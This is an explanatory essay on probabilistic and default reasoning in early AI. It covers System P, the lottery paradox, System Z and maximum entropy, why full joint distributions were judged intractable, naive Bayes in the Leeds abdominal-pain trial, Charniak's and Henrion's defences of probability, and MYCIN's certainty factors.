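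On this reading, "birds fly" and "turkeys don't fly" are compatible as long as turkeys are rare among birds. If every turkey is a bird and at least 1 − ε of turkeys are flightless, then turkeys can make up at most ε/(1 − ε) of birds, because otherwise flightless turkeys alone would make up more than ε of birds. The two rules therefore entail "birds are normally not turkeys".

Kraus and colleagues studied a system of six inference rules, now called System P, for statements of the form "if a, normally b". The last column below gives a lower bound on the probability of each rule's conclusion when each of its premises has probability at least 1 − ε.

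| Rule | What it allows | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Conclude "if a, normally a" | 1 |
| Left logical equivalence | Replace the condition by a logically equivalent one | 1 − ε |
| Right weakening | Replace the conclusion by something it logically implies | 1 − ε |
| And | From "if a, normally b" and "if a, normally c", conclude "if a, normally b and c" | 1 − 2ε |
| Or | From "if a, normally c" and "if b, normally c", conclude "if a or b, normally c" | 1 − 2ε |
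| Cautious monotonicity | From "if a, normally b" and "if a, normally c", conclude "if a and b, normally c" | 1 − ε/(1 − ε) |

Cautious monotonicity replaces full monotonicity. It lets a reasoner add b to the premise a and keep the conclusion c, but only if b was also expected given a. The guarantee in the table follows from the previous section's lower limit on a revised probability, (p + q − 1)/q, where p is now P(c | a) and q is P(b | a). Setting both to 1 − ε gives (1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε), or 1 − ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.99 for ε = 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The rule does not protect the conclusion that a bird flies when the bird turns out to be a turkey, because we don't expect a bird to be a turkey.

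Full monotonicity and chaining both fail. Every turkey is a bird and birds normally fly, but it does not follow that turkeys normally fly. Kraus and colleagues prove that, given the other rules, unrestricted chaining would restore full monotonicity.

A rule of the form "if a, normally b" follows from a finite, consistent set of such rules in Adams's sense exactly when the six inference rules can derive it. In a proof in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, Lehmann and Magidor rank possible worlds from most to least normal and give each rank ε times the total probability of the one before. As ε shrinks, the probability of b given a approaches 1 if b is true in all the most normal worlds where a is true, and otherwise stays at least a fixed distance below 1. System P can therefore be justified either by very high probabilities or by what is true in the most normal cases.

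### Why a fixed threshold fails

A simpler way to turn probabilities into conclusions is to accept every statement whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. In 1961, the philosopher Henry Kyburg showed why this goes wrong, using what is now called the lottery paradox.

Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which wins, and a program accepts any statement with probability at least 0.985. Each ticket loses with probability 0.99, so the program accepts "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on up to ticket 100. If it can also combine accepted statements, as the And rule allows, it must accept that every ticket loses, even though one ticket is certain to win. If it can't combine them, it accepts "ticket 1 loses" and "ticket 2 loses" but not "tickets 1 and 2 both lose", which has probability 0.98.

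Cautious monotonicity fails as well. Suppose the organisers announce losing tickets one at a time, starting with ticket 1. After 34 announcements, 66 tickets remain, and ticket 100 loses with probability 65/66, or about 0.9848. The program stops accepting that ticket 100 will lose, even though it had already accepted that each of the announced tickets would lose. Kraus and colleagues note that any reading of "normally" as "with probability above some fixed number less than 1" has this defect. With a higher threshold, the same failure occurs in a larger lottery.

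Adams's reading avoids the contradiction by excluding the lottery. At least one ticket must lose with probability no higher than 0.99, so no distribution can give all 100 rules of the form "ticket 1 normally loses" a probability above 0.99. Their probabilities therefore cannot all approach 1 together, and the rules fail Adams's test for consistency. But his reading idealises ordinary defaults. If 10 per cent of birds cannot fly, then "birds fly" has probability 0.9, and a chain of inferences from it can lose a lot of certainty at each step.

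The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory of belief, from the 2010s, offers a way to keep a threshold. A person accepts a statement only if it would stay probable, say above one half, given any fact compatible with what she accepts. When there are finitely many possibilities, this amounts to finding a set of them in which each is more probable than everything outside the set combined. She accepts whatever is true in every possibility in the set. She can then combine accepted statements freely, because they all follow from one strongest belief.

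"Ticket 1 loses" fails this test. If the reasoner learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, she should give "ticket 1 loses" probability 1/2. No claim that narrows the winner to a smaller set of tickets passes either, so she accepts only that some ticket wins.

The theory works better for birds, at first. Among birds, the joint table gives flying non-turkeys probability 0.8975 and everything else 0.1025, so the person accepts that the bird is a flying non-turkey, and hence that it flies. But suppose the model also divides the flying non-turkeys into twenty equally common kinds, each with probability about 0.045. Learning that the bird is either of the first kind or flightless would lower the probability that it flies to 0.045/0.145, or about 0.31. She can therefore no longer accept that it flies, even though the probability is still 0.9 before she learns anything more. The strongest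 statement that passes the test is now only that the bird is not a flying turkey.

Her beliefs therefore depend on how finely the model divides the possibilities. Leitgeb accepts this, and holds that belief depends on the distinctions that matter in a given context. This is a serious problem for a program that must keep adding distinctions, because each one can remove an accepted conclusion without changing that conclusion's probability.

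### Brown birds

In System P, the rule that birds fly does not imply that brown birds fly. Suppose one bird in 100 is brown, no brown bird flies, and every other bird does. Then P(flies | bird) is 0.99 but P(flies | brown bird) is 0. Making brown birds rarer brings the first probability as close to 1 as we like and leaves the second at 0. Cautious monotonicity does not apply here, because it would also require the rule that birds are normally brown.

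Lehmann and Magidor regard this as a serious defect and propose a further requirement, rational monotonicity. Under it, if a's are normally c, then a's that are also b should normally be c, unless a's are normally not b. Brown birds therefore normally fly, unless the rules imply that birds are normally not brown. The requirement doesn't cover turkeys because, as shown above, birds are normally not turkeys.

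Requiring rational monotonicity is not enough to conclude that brown birds fly. Many systems of conclusions satisfy it, including one in which birds are normally not brown and brown birds do not fly. Lehmann and Magidor prove that the conclusions shared by all these systems are exactly those System P already gives, so a reasoner who wants more has to choose one of the systems.

Chaining has the same gap, and filling it carelessly can cause large errors. Amarger, Dubois and Prade point out in *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities* that if A's are usually B's and B's are usually C's, the share of A's that are C's can still be anything from 0 to 1. If we presume that being an A makes no further difference once we know something is a B, that share is at least P(C | B) × P(B | A). For turkeys, birds and flight, this gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, but the true figure is 0.05. To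 be workable, the presumption has to give way to the rule about turkeys.

### System Z and maximum entropy

Pearl's System Z (1990) does this by ranking rules, and is a version of what Lehmann and Magidor call rational closure. Take four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, turkeys are birds, turkeys don't fly. A rule goes into the first layer if some case it applies to breaks none of the four. A bird that flies and has wings puts the first two rules there. Every turkey breaks at least one rule, because a turkey that is a bird breaks one whether or not it flies. The two turkey rules therefore go into a second layer. A case has rank 0 if it breaks no rules, 1 if it breaks only first-layer rules, and 2 if it breaks a second-layer rule. Lower ranks are more normal, and a conclusion holds if the most normal case where it is true has a lower rank than the most normal case where it is false.

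| Case | Rules it breaks | Rank in System Z | Cost under maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying, winged bird, not a turkey | none | 0 | 0 |
| Flightless, winged bird, not a turkey | birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Flightless, winged turkey | birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Flightless, wingless turkey | birds fly, birds have wings | 1 | 2 |
| Flying, winged turkey | turkeys don't fly | 2 | 2 |

We conclude that birds fly because a flying bird can have rank 0 and a flightless one has at least rank 1. We conclude that turkeys don't fly because a flightless turkey can have rank 1 and a flying one has rank 2. Being brown breaks no rule, so it changes no rank, and we can conclude that brown birds fly and brown turkeys do not. Finding such conclusions takes fairly little computation by the standards of logic, since Lehmann and Magidor's method needs at most on the order of n² tests of logical consistency for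 n rules.

The main objection to System Z is that a group that is exceptional in one respect inherits none of the larger group's other typical properties. In the table, flightless turkeys have rank 1 whether or not they have wings, so we cannot use System Z to conclude that turkeys have wings.

Lehmann and Magidor discuss a similar case, in which Swedes are normally tall and blond. They defend drawing no conclusion about the hair of a short Swede. If short Swedes turn out to be mostly blond, a rule saying so is easy to add. But if the system had presumed that they are blond and only half of them are, no rule could correct it, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" is also false. That is a good reason for caution in a system that can only state positive rules. It is less persuasive for turkeys and wings, where most people would draw the conclusion and be right.

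In *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1990), Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl reach this conclusion by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that give every rule a probability of at least 1 − ε. Entropy, −Σ P(w) log P(w) summed over all possible worlds w, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice assumes as little as possible beyond the rules.

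When ε is very small, each rule that a world breaks multiplies the world's probability by that rule's power of ε, so the exponents add up. Rules in the first layer have exponent 1. A rule in a later layer has an exponent 1 higher than the smallest total among worlds where the rule applies and holds. "Turkeys don't fly" has exponent 2, because a flightless turkey already breaks "birds fly". A wingless, flightless turkey breaks two rules, for a total of 2, while a winged, flightless one has a total of only 1. The probability that a turkey lacks wings is therefore of order ε, so under this method we conclude that turkeys have wings.

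Maximum entropy is harder to compute because the equations for the penalties for breaking rules can involve a number of worlds that grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Goldszmidt and colleagues give a quick procedure only for sets of rules in which each rule can be broken without breaking any other.

Grosof objects that maximum entropy mixes two assumptions, that unmentioned facts are irrelevant and that unmentioned possibilities are equally likely. With no rules, it gives every combination of truth values the same probability, so an unknown animal is a bird with probability 1/2. The answer also depends on the vocabulary. A car is red with probability 1/2 if the model's only colours are "red" and "not red", and with probability 1/3 if they are red, blue and green.

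Maximum entropy can also mishandle causes. Suppose a model has two propositions, "there is a burglary" and "the alarm sounds". With no constraints, maximum entropy gives each of the four combinations probability 1/4, so a burglary has probability 1/2. Now add that a burglary always sets off the alarm. This rules out a burglary without an alarm, the other three combinations get 1/3 each, and the probability of a burglary falls to 1/3. But how the alarm responds to burglars is no evidence of how often they come. The error arises because the constraint does not record which event causes the other. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, later developed a system that combines default rules of different strengths with a treatment of causation.

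## How many numbers does a full joint distribution need, and why did that turn researchers away?

A full joint distribution over n yes/no propositions needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is 1,023 for ten propositions, about 10¹⁵ for fifty and about 10⁹⁰ for three hundred. Default rules appealed to AI researchers partly because they work without numbers.

### Two rearrangements that do not help

The chain rule does not reduce the number of probabilities needed, however many propositions there are. For ten propositions, its factors need 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 numbers, 512 of them for the tenth proposition alone. *Learnability of Parameter-Bounded Bayes Nets* (2024) gives the same count for a Bayesian network that links every one of n binary variables to every other, which can represent any distribution over them but needs 2ⁿ − 1 parameters.

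A program could instead store only the answers it will have to give. Suppose it must report the probability of one disease for any patient, based on m possible findings. Each finding may be present, absent or still unknown, so there are 3ᵐ states of evidence, and each needs its own answer. With ten findings, the list of answers needs 59,049 numbers, while the joint table for the disease and the findings needs only 2,047.

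| Findings (m) | Joint table for one disease and m findings | Stored answers, one per state of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 2.1 million | about 3.5 billion |
| 50 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ | about 7 × 10²³ |
| 300 | about 4 × 10⁹⁰ | about 10¹⁴³ |

The table is smaller because it holds only the fully specified cases. The program computes the probability of every other case by adding rows, which saves storage but takes more arithmetic.

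### Four separate costs

The first problem is storage. At eight bytes per number, a table for thirty propositions takes about 8.6 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, but a table for fifty takes about 9 petabytes. The philosopher John Pollock gives the example of a robot exploring Mars. A camera with a grid of ten by ten pixels in three colours, far too coarse to be useful, would give it 300 variables. If each variable has two values, the table needs about 10⁹⁰ numbers, which Pollock compares in *The Need for an Epistemology* with an estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

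Getting the numbers from an expert is harder than storing them. An expert who supplied one a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about two days for ten propositions and nearly nine years for twenty. The entries also become too small to judge. With fifty propositions they average about 10⁻¹⁵, and nobody can tell whether a particular combination of fifty facts has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻¹⁷.

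Experts find conditional probabilities easier to judge, but the ones they give can easily contradict each other. Suppose a doctor says that 1 per cent of patients have a disease, that 90 per cent of those have a rash, and that half of the patients with the rash have the disease. These figures imply that 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 per cent of all patients have the rash. If she also says that 10 per cent have it, no distribution fits all four statements.

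Data, such as hospital records, could replace the expert, but a full table needs an enormous amount of it. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) states the standard result for learning an arbitrary distribution over N possible combinations. To come within ε of the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples must be proportional to

(N + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The error ε is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the entries' absolute errors and equals the largest error in the probability of any event. If we ignore the constant factor, an error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 records with ten propositions and about 10¹⁷ with fifty. No estimation method can avoid this, because the result is a lower limit as well as an upper one. Thirty-three yes/no findings have 8.6 billion combinations, more than one for every living person.

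The figure falls sharply if each proposition depends directly on only a few others. When that number is at most d, about 2ᵈ × n / ε² samples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, according to *Testing Bayesian Networks* (2016). Fifty propositions with at most two direct influences each would need roughly 20,000 records for the same error of 0.1. The number of samples now grows exponentially with d instead of n, because the learner still has to see each combination of direct influences often enough. Researchers therefore usually limit d, as *Near-Optimal Degree Testing for Bayes Nets* (2023) explains, and treat the unrestricted problem as infeasible.

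The last problem is the time needed to answer a question. Finding P(b | e) from a joint table means adding up the rows that agree with the evidence. If the table covers fifty propositions and the values of five are known, 2⁴⁵ rows remain, about 3.5 × 10¹³. At a billion additions a second, one answer takes nearly ten hours. A model with few numbers can still require a long sum, so solving the first three problems does not necessarily solve this one.

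### What the early critics objected to

Later accounts tend to combine these difficulties. *Computational Difficulties*, a University of Washington lecture slide, gives a common version. Attempts to build systems on probability theory began in the 1960s, and researchers abandoned them because Gorry (1973) considered the calculations intractable and McCarthy and Hayes (1969) thought probabilities "epistemologically inadequate".

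In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program that decides what to do by deducing, from sentences in a formal language, that a certain strategy will reach its goal. They call a representation epistemologically adequate if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts it actually has. A description of the world as particles and forces may be true, but nobody can use it to record that John is at home. They were not using the term to complain about calculation or about 2ⁿ.

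They gave probability only a few lines. They agreed that their formalism would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence, partly because the necessary information is "not ordinarily available". This objection applies to small models as much as to large ones. Someone who has no idea how often a telephone directory contains a misprint can't supply that probability, even for a model with only three propositions.

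Elsewhere in the same paper, they did object to a representation partly because of its size. They noted that describing a person's knowledge as the state of a machine might take 2 to the power 10¹⁰ states. Even there, they thought the more serious problem was that we never know a person well enough to list his internal states.

Their other reason was that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to statements with quantifiers, such as "all" and "some", in a way that matches how convinced people are. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gives an example that shows the difficulty, although he uses it for a different purpose, in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (2013). People see photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all of them men, and must judge whether all priests are male. A reasonable model gives that statement a starting probability of 0.1 and raises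 it to 0.6 after eleven photographs. If the photographs instead show babies born in Brazil last year, a reasonable model treats each baby's sex as a separate coin toss. The probability that all 5 million are boys then starts at about 2 to the power −5,000,000, and each photograph of a boy only doubles it. The two statements have the same form, so we need to know about priests and babies to see that they should be treated differently.

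Gorry's objection is less clear. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams (1976) cites Gorry's 1973 work as an example of asking experienced physicians for probabilities when data were missing, which concerns the second problem rather than the fourth. Two colleagues in medical AI, the computer scientist Peter Szolovits and the physician Stephen Pauker, later recalled that Gorry had rejected the older probabilistic methods along with flowcharts. Neither account mentions the load of calculation.

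Adams thought the main practical obstacle to using Bayes' theorem was the lack of data good enough to estimate the probabilities. Assuming that pieces of evidence are independent reduces the need for data, but he judged that most realistic applications would still require an unmanageable number of estimates. For example, a model covering 500 diseases and 3,000 findings needs 1.5 million probabilities of a finding given a disease, even if no finding affects any other.

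In 1978, Szolovits and Pauker reviewed the first generation of medical AI programs. Fifteen years later, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, they summarized what they had argued about probability. Accounting fully for dependence between findings would need "vast numbers of estimated joint probabilities" even for a small problem, while assuming that everything was independent was plainly wrong. They had also tried a middle way with PIP, a diagnostic program whose knowledge was a network of causal and associative links. They assigned a prior probability to every node and a conditional probability to every link. These probabilities over-constrained the model, as in the rash example, and adjusting them step by step did not lead to a solution.

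### The existing escape: naive Bayes

Statisticians and physicians already had a way to diagnose disease without a joint table. It rests on two assumptions, that the patient has exactly one of the diseases on a list, and that the findings are conditionally independent given the disease. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of disease d given findings s₁ to sₘ:

P(d | s₁, …, sₘ) = P(d) × P(s₁ | d) × … × P(sₘ | d) / P(s₁, …, sₘ).

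The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all the diseases on the list. The method, now called naive Bayes or independence Bayes, needs 7 + 8 × 30 = 247 numbers for eight diagnoses and thirty yes/no findings, compared with about 8.6 billion for the joint table.

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon, and his colleagues tested a program of this kind at the General Infirmary in Leeds during 1971 and published the results in 1972. They studied 304 patients who came into hospital with sudden abdominal pain. The registrar, a middle-ranking doctor, recorded each patient's history and signs, and the program computed probabilities from that record. The clinical team did not see the program's answer, so the answer could not influence treatment. The researchers compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final one, which usually came from an operation.

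| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons (junior doctors, 266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% (242 of 304) |
| Program | 91.8% (279 of 304) |

The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the senior clinicians recognised 75. If the surgeons had followed the program's advice, they would have operated unnecessarily on six patients. They actually performed more than twenty operations that found nothing wrong, and six patients with appendicitis waited more than eight hours for surgery. The senior clinicians had some advantage in the comparison because they often saw a patient hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer.

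The "acute abdomen" suited the method, and Hasman, a specialist in medical informatics, points out in a commentary on the trial that it was chosen deliberately. Seven diagnoses covered more than 95 per cent of the patients, doctors reach them mostly from symptoms and physical signs, and an operation usually shows which diagnosis is correct. Even so, eight of the program's 25 errors involved patients whose conditions were not on its list, so it could not have diagnosed them. Two more involved patients whose doctors could not agree on what to enter.

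In a later test of the Leeds program elsewhere in the British health service, the accuracy of initial diagnoses reportedly rose from 45.6 to 65.3 per cent, and the share of appendicitis patients with a perforated appendix fell from 23.7 to 11.5 per cent. These figures compare the test period with the period before it, so other changes in the hospitals may explain some of the improvement. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the view that probability was useless in practice.

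The independence assumption can still cause large errors. In an example that the decision analyst Max Henrion wrote in the year of the Chernobyl nuclear accident, a radio bulletin reports that the accident may have killed several thousand people, and then television and newspapers report the same. All of them turn out to have relied on one unconfirmed telephone interview. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.05 that thousands died, and each report would be five times as likely if they had. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 125 and raise the probability to 0.87. Three reports of the same interview multiply the odds by only 5, which raises the probability to 0.21. Naive Bayes gives 0.87 in both cases because it cannot represent the interview behind the reports.

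### Charniak's three objections

In 1983 the computer scientist Eugene Charniak set out why most researchers in medical AI had rejected Bayesian statistics. He had begun writing to explain the limitations of the approach and, to his "initial horror", found them less important the more he examined them. Charniak, in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, lists three objections:

1. In its pure form, the method needs an impossible number of parameters.
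2. The only way to avoid this is to make absurd assumptions of independence.
3. The method works only when the patient has a single disease.

He accepted the first objection. A patient's combination of fifty or sixty findings is probably unique in history, so nobody can have collected statistics on it. But he thought this mattered little, because the second objection was wrong.

Charniak argued that researchers had confused two assumptions. One, that symptoms are independent in the whole population, is clearly false, since vomiting and diarrhoea often have the same cause. But it affects only the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is the same for every disease. Suppose a tenth of a doctor's patients have a stomach infection, and that vomiting and diarrhoea each occur in 80 per cent of them and 2 per cent of the others, independently within each group. Each symptom then occurs in 9.8 per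 cent of patients. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.0096 as the probability of both, but the true figure is about 0.064. With the wrong denominator, the formula gives infection an impossible "probability" of 6.7, and no infection 0.037. Their ratio, 178 to 1, is still correct, so dividing each by their sum gives the right probability of infection, 0.994.

The other assumption is that symptoms are independent given the disease, and the ranking can change if it fails. Charniak answered that doctors already explain many such failures by an intermediate condition that produces several symptoms, and that a program can include this condition too. Where there is no natural intermediate condition, he suggested storing a special probability for the combination of symptoms. For example, a second heart murmur is not independent of the first in patients with heart disease, and doctors have to learn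 how the two are related.

He also pointed out that strong dependence between symptoms would defeat any method, not just a Bayesian one. If the significance of each symptom changes drastically with the exact set of other symptoms, any program needs information about all those sets, whether or not it uses probabilities. This seems right as a reply to people who proposed replacing probability with another calculus, but it doesn't show that the dependences in medicine are mild.

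Charniak largely conceded the third objection. A modeller can treat every combination of diseases as a new disease, but 500 diseases form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million triples. He suggested using probabilities to rank the diseases and then borrowing a procedure from INTERNIST, a diagnostic program for internal medicine. The procedure picks the best explanation, removes the symptoms it explains, and repeats this for the remaining symptoms. He admitted that this step does not come from Bayesian statistics.

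### Judgements instead of frequencies

Charniak's reply to the shortage of data was that doctors have rough estimates. They learn in medical school how often a disease produces a symptom, and they know how common diseases are to within a few orders of magnitude. Rough estimates are much better than none. Suppose one disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and another 1 in 1,000,000, and the findings are 20 times as likely under the rarer one. The common disease is still 50 times as probable. If the doctor underestimates the ratio of the two frequencies by a factor of ten, the common disease still comes out 5 times as probable. A program that leaves out how common the diseases are favours the rare one by 20 to 1. Charniak noted that several programs of the time did this, which amounts to treating all diseases as equally common.

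Others defended the use of judgement more generally. In *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, Henrion (1986) agrees that a complete distribution has too many parameters to specify in practice. He then lists nine common objections to probability and summarises the replies of Peter Cheeseman (1985), Judea Pearl and David Spiegelhalter. The first objection is that probability needs vast amounts of data or unreasonable numbers of expert judgements.

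On this view, the demand for data comes from reading probabilities as frequencies. If a probability is a person's degree of belief given what she knows, she can state one without a large sample and improve it as data arrive. Cheeseman and Spiegelhalter suggested that when she is unsure of the number, she give a range, or a distribution describing how the number might change after she consults a particular source.

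Treating probabilities as degrees of belief partly answers McCarthy and Hayes, because an expert can supply numbers where no statistics exist. But it doesn't reduce how many numbers are needed. An expert would still have to supply a million degrees of belief in place of a million frequencies. Henrion argues that people face the same limits as programs, so an expert's knowledge of dependences cannot take the form of a full table. It must be sparse, with most variables not directly related to each other, and people find it fairly easy to judge whether two variables are directly related.

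Looking back, Szolovits and Pauker credited Gregory Cooper and Pearl with the insight that only a very small subset of the possible links matters, even in a large network of diseases and symptoms. They added that geneticists studying inbred family trees had published equivalent techniques in 1975, but computer scientists did not notice them until years later.

### Does a small model have to exist?

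Henrion's argument makes it plausible that an expert's knowledge has a short description, but it doesn't show that the description consists of probabilities and independences. Many advocates of probability also argued that it is the only rational way to handle uncertainty. They relied on theorems such as those of Richard Cox and Bruno de Finetti. Cox derived the axioms of probability from conditions on how a reasoner assigns and updates numerical beliefs. De Finetti showed that a person whose bets violate the axioms can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

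Davis accepts the theorems for the sake of argument but denies that they help with the number of parameters. They establish that some distribution fits a rational reasoner's beliefs. A distribution over k propositions can have up to 2ᵏ − 1 independent parameters, and almost all distributions, in the mathematical sense, have that many. A useful distribution has far fewer, typically a small multiple of k or at most of k², and the theorems don't imply that one of these will fit.

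He also points out that the axioms barely constrain how evidence changes a probability. Six pieces of evidence can form 64 sets, counting the empty set, and a conclusion X has a probability given each one. Any 64 numbers strictly between 0 and 1 are consistent with the axioms. This is possible for the same reason that "turkey" could overturn "bird". If a larger set of evidence is rare enough among cases with the smaller sets, it can give X any probability without changing the probabilities given the smaller sets.

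Davis gives an example in which a rule without probabilities is simpler than a Bayesian network. Job applicants take a ten-question test and pass if they score five or more. Employers hire 90 per cent of those who pass and reject 90 per cent of those who fail. One programmer writes the rule "predict an offer if the score is at least five" and is right 90 per cent of the time. Another builds a Bayesian network in which all ten answers feed directly into the hiring decision. This network needs a separate probability for each of the 1,024 patterns of answers, and about a million examples to learn them accurately. A third adds hidden variables between the answers and the decision, which reduces the parameters to 84 but makes the network harder to train.

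A fourth programmer uses a probability model that adds up the score, compares it with five, and follows the result with probability 0.9. Davis remarks that this adds essentially nothing to the first programmer's rule. But it shows that a very small probability model exists here, so the example is not evidence that probability itself needs many numbers. The difficulty is finding that model, because the programmer has to know that only the total score matters, and the axioms of probability don't help with that.

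Pollock doubted that networks could solve the problem even in principle. He calculated that if a network let a modeller record only one in every trillion of the 2³⁰⁰ probabilities, the modeller would still need about 10⁷⁸. This assumes that a sparse network saves a fixed fraction of the numbers, but the saving grows with the number of variables. If each of 300 yes/no variables depends directly on at most two others, the whole network needs at most 300 × 4 = 1,200 numbers.

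Pollock supported his doubt with a puzzle. A table holds 300 blocks, half of them greasy, and nobody knows which. Pressing a block's button makes a robot arm try to remove it. The arm always succeeds if the block is not greasy and succeeds one time in ten if it is. Each removed block earns 100 dollars, each press costs 2 dollars, and a look at the table costs 1 dollar. The player has 300 turns. Everyone Pollock asked immediately gave the best plan, which is to press every button once and never look.

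Exactly half the blocks are greasy, so if one block stays on the table after its button is pressed, every other block is slightly less likely to be greasy. Pollock argued that a network without variables for greasiness would need a separate probability for every set of blocks still on the table, or about 2³⁰⁰ probabilities. He thought adding those variables would create a forbidden cycle, because greasiness affects whether a block stays and whether it stays affects the probability that it is greasy.

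The second half of this argument is mistaken. The network needs an arrow only from greasiness to staying. Conditioning on whether a block stayed updates the probability that it is greasy, just as hearing an alarm raises the probability of a burglary without any arrow from alarm to burglary. To ensure that exactly half the blocks are greasy, the modeller can go through them in order and keep a running count. If c of the blocks so far are greasy and r blocks remain, the next one is greasy with probability (150 − c)/r. This formula and the two success rates specify the distribution for all 300 blocks.

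Pollock also claimed that no existing planning program could solve the puzzle, and a compact model does not refute that. Although the description fits in a few lines, a planner would still have to work out which of an enormous number of sequences of presses and looks earns the most money.

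## Did the alternatives to probability avoid the problem?

Builders of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, needed a way to handle uncertainty with few numbers. Many chose certainty factors, which Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and recommended treatment. In *Heckerthoughts*, Heckerman (2023) recalls joining Stanford's AI program as a student in the early 1980s, after six years of studying physics, and being surprised when he was told that certainty factors were a better measure of uncertainty than probability.

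### How certainty factors work

MYCIN stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if e, then h", where e is a piece of evidence and h is a hypothesis. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how much learning e changes belief in h. A factor of 1 means that e proves h, −1 that e disproves it, and 0 that e makes no difference. The factor is not the probability of h, so a rare disease can still be very unlikely after evidence with a factor of 0.9.

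Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, explains the arithmetic with a story about a Mr Holmes. Dr Watson, a neighbour with a taste for practical jokes, telephones to say that he can hear Holmes's burglar alarm. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour despite occasional drinking, reports the same. Holmes has three rules:

- If Watson calls, the alarm has sounded (0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, the alarm has sounded (0.9).
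- If the alarm has sounded, there is a burglary (0.99).

When two rules support the same hypothesis with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y − xy. Watson's call and Gibbons's call together give the alarm a factor of 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Watson's call alone gives 0.5, and Gibbons's call adds nine tenths of the remaining 0.5. Two negative factors combine as x + y + xy. If one factor is positive and the other negative, the combined factor is their sum divided by 1 minus the smaller absolute value, so 0.9 and −0.5 give 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

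When the conclusion of one rule is the premise of the next, the program multiplies their factors. The calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If a premise joins several conditions with "and", the program uses the smallest of their factors. Suppose a patient's grimace supports chest pain with a factor of 0.7, clutching the throat supports shortness of breath with 0.9, and the two symptoms together support a heart attack with 0.9. The smaller symptom factor is 0.7, so the factor for a heart attack is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63.

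This scheme needs one number per rule, and each answer takes a few multiplications and additions. Linda van der Gaag, a Dutch computer scientist, gives this simplicity as one reason the model was widely used in the 1980s, though critics called it ad hoc (*The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*). In the Holmes example, it also improves on naive Bayes, which would treat the two calls as independent given a burglary. The calls remain dependent because both neighbours are responding to the alarm, which the rules include as a separate step.

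### Locality and detachment

The rules take little computation to apply because they share two properties with logical rules, locality and detachment. For the rule "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet", locality means that anyone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they do not meet, whatever else she knows. Detachment means that she can draw this conclusion however she found out that the lines are parallel. Together these properties make a rule modular, so a program can apply it by checking only its premise.

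Modularity also lets a programmer add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, which was a main attraction of rule-based programs. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz separate two claims that people had confused, that the program will still run after somebody adds a rule and that the remaining rules will still be correct. Both claims are true for logical rules, because classical logic is monotonic, but only the first is true in general for uncertain rules, because a new fact can change how strongly any other fact supports a hypothesis.

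### The earthquake and the shared source

Suppose Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and then hears a newscast reporting one. His rules now include "if there is a newscast, there was an earthquake" (0.9998) and "if there was an earthquake, the alarm has sounded" (0.96). Together they raise the factor for the alarm from 0.95 to about 0.998. The factor for burglary should fall, because an earthquake explains the alarm away, but the rule from alarm to burglary passes the increase on by detachment and raises it from 0.94 to about 0.99.

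Heckerman also gives Holmes a full probability model, which allows a check. In it, a burglary has probability 0.0001 before any evidence. A positive factor c corresponds to multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by 1/(1 − c), for reasons given below, so the model's probabilities can be turned into the factors that the rules ought to produce:

| Evidence | Probability of alarm | Probability of burglary | Correct factor for burglary | Factor from the rules |
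|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both calls | 17% | 0.16% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 73% | 0.06% | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The rules get the calls exactly right, but they fail on the newscast, which makes the alarm more likely and a burglary less likely. No rule that passes belief from alarm to burglary can produce both changes.

Adding a rule "if there was an earthquake, there is no burglary", with a factor of −0.7, does not help. If nobody had telephoned, news of an earthquake should barely have changed Holmes's belief in a burglary, but because of locality the new rule would lower it anyway.

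Evidence from a shared source causes a different error. In Henrion's Chernobyl example, each news report multiplies the odds by five, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.8. Three such reports combine to 0.992, but if they all repeat one telephone interview, the combined factor should still be 0.8. The combination formula can't correct for this because, by detachment, it doesn't include where the reports came from.

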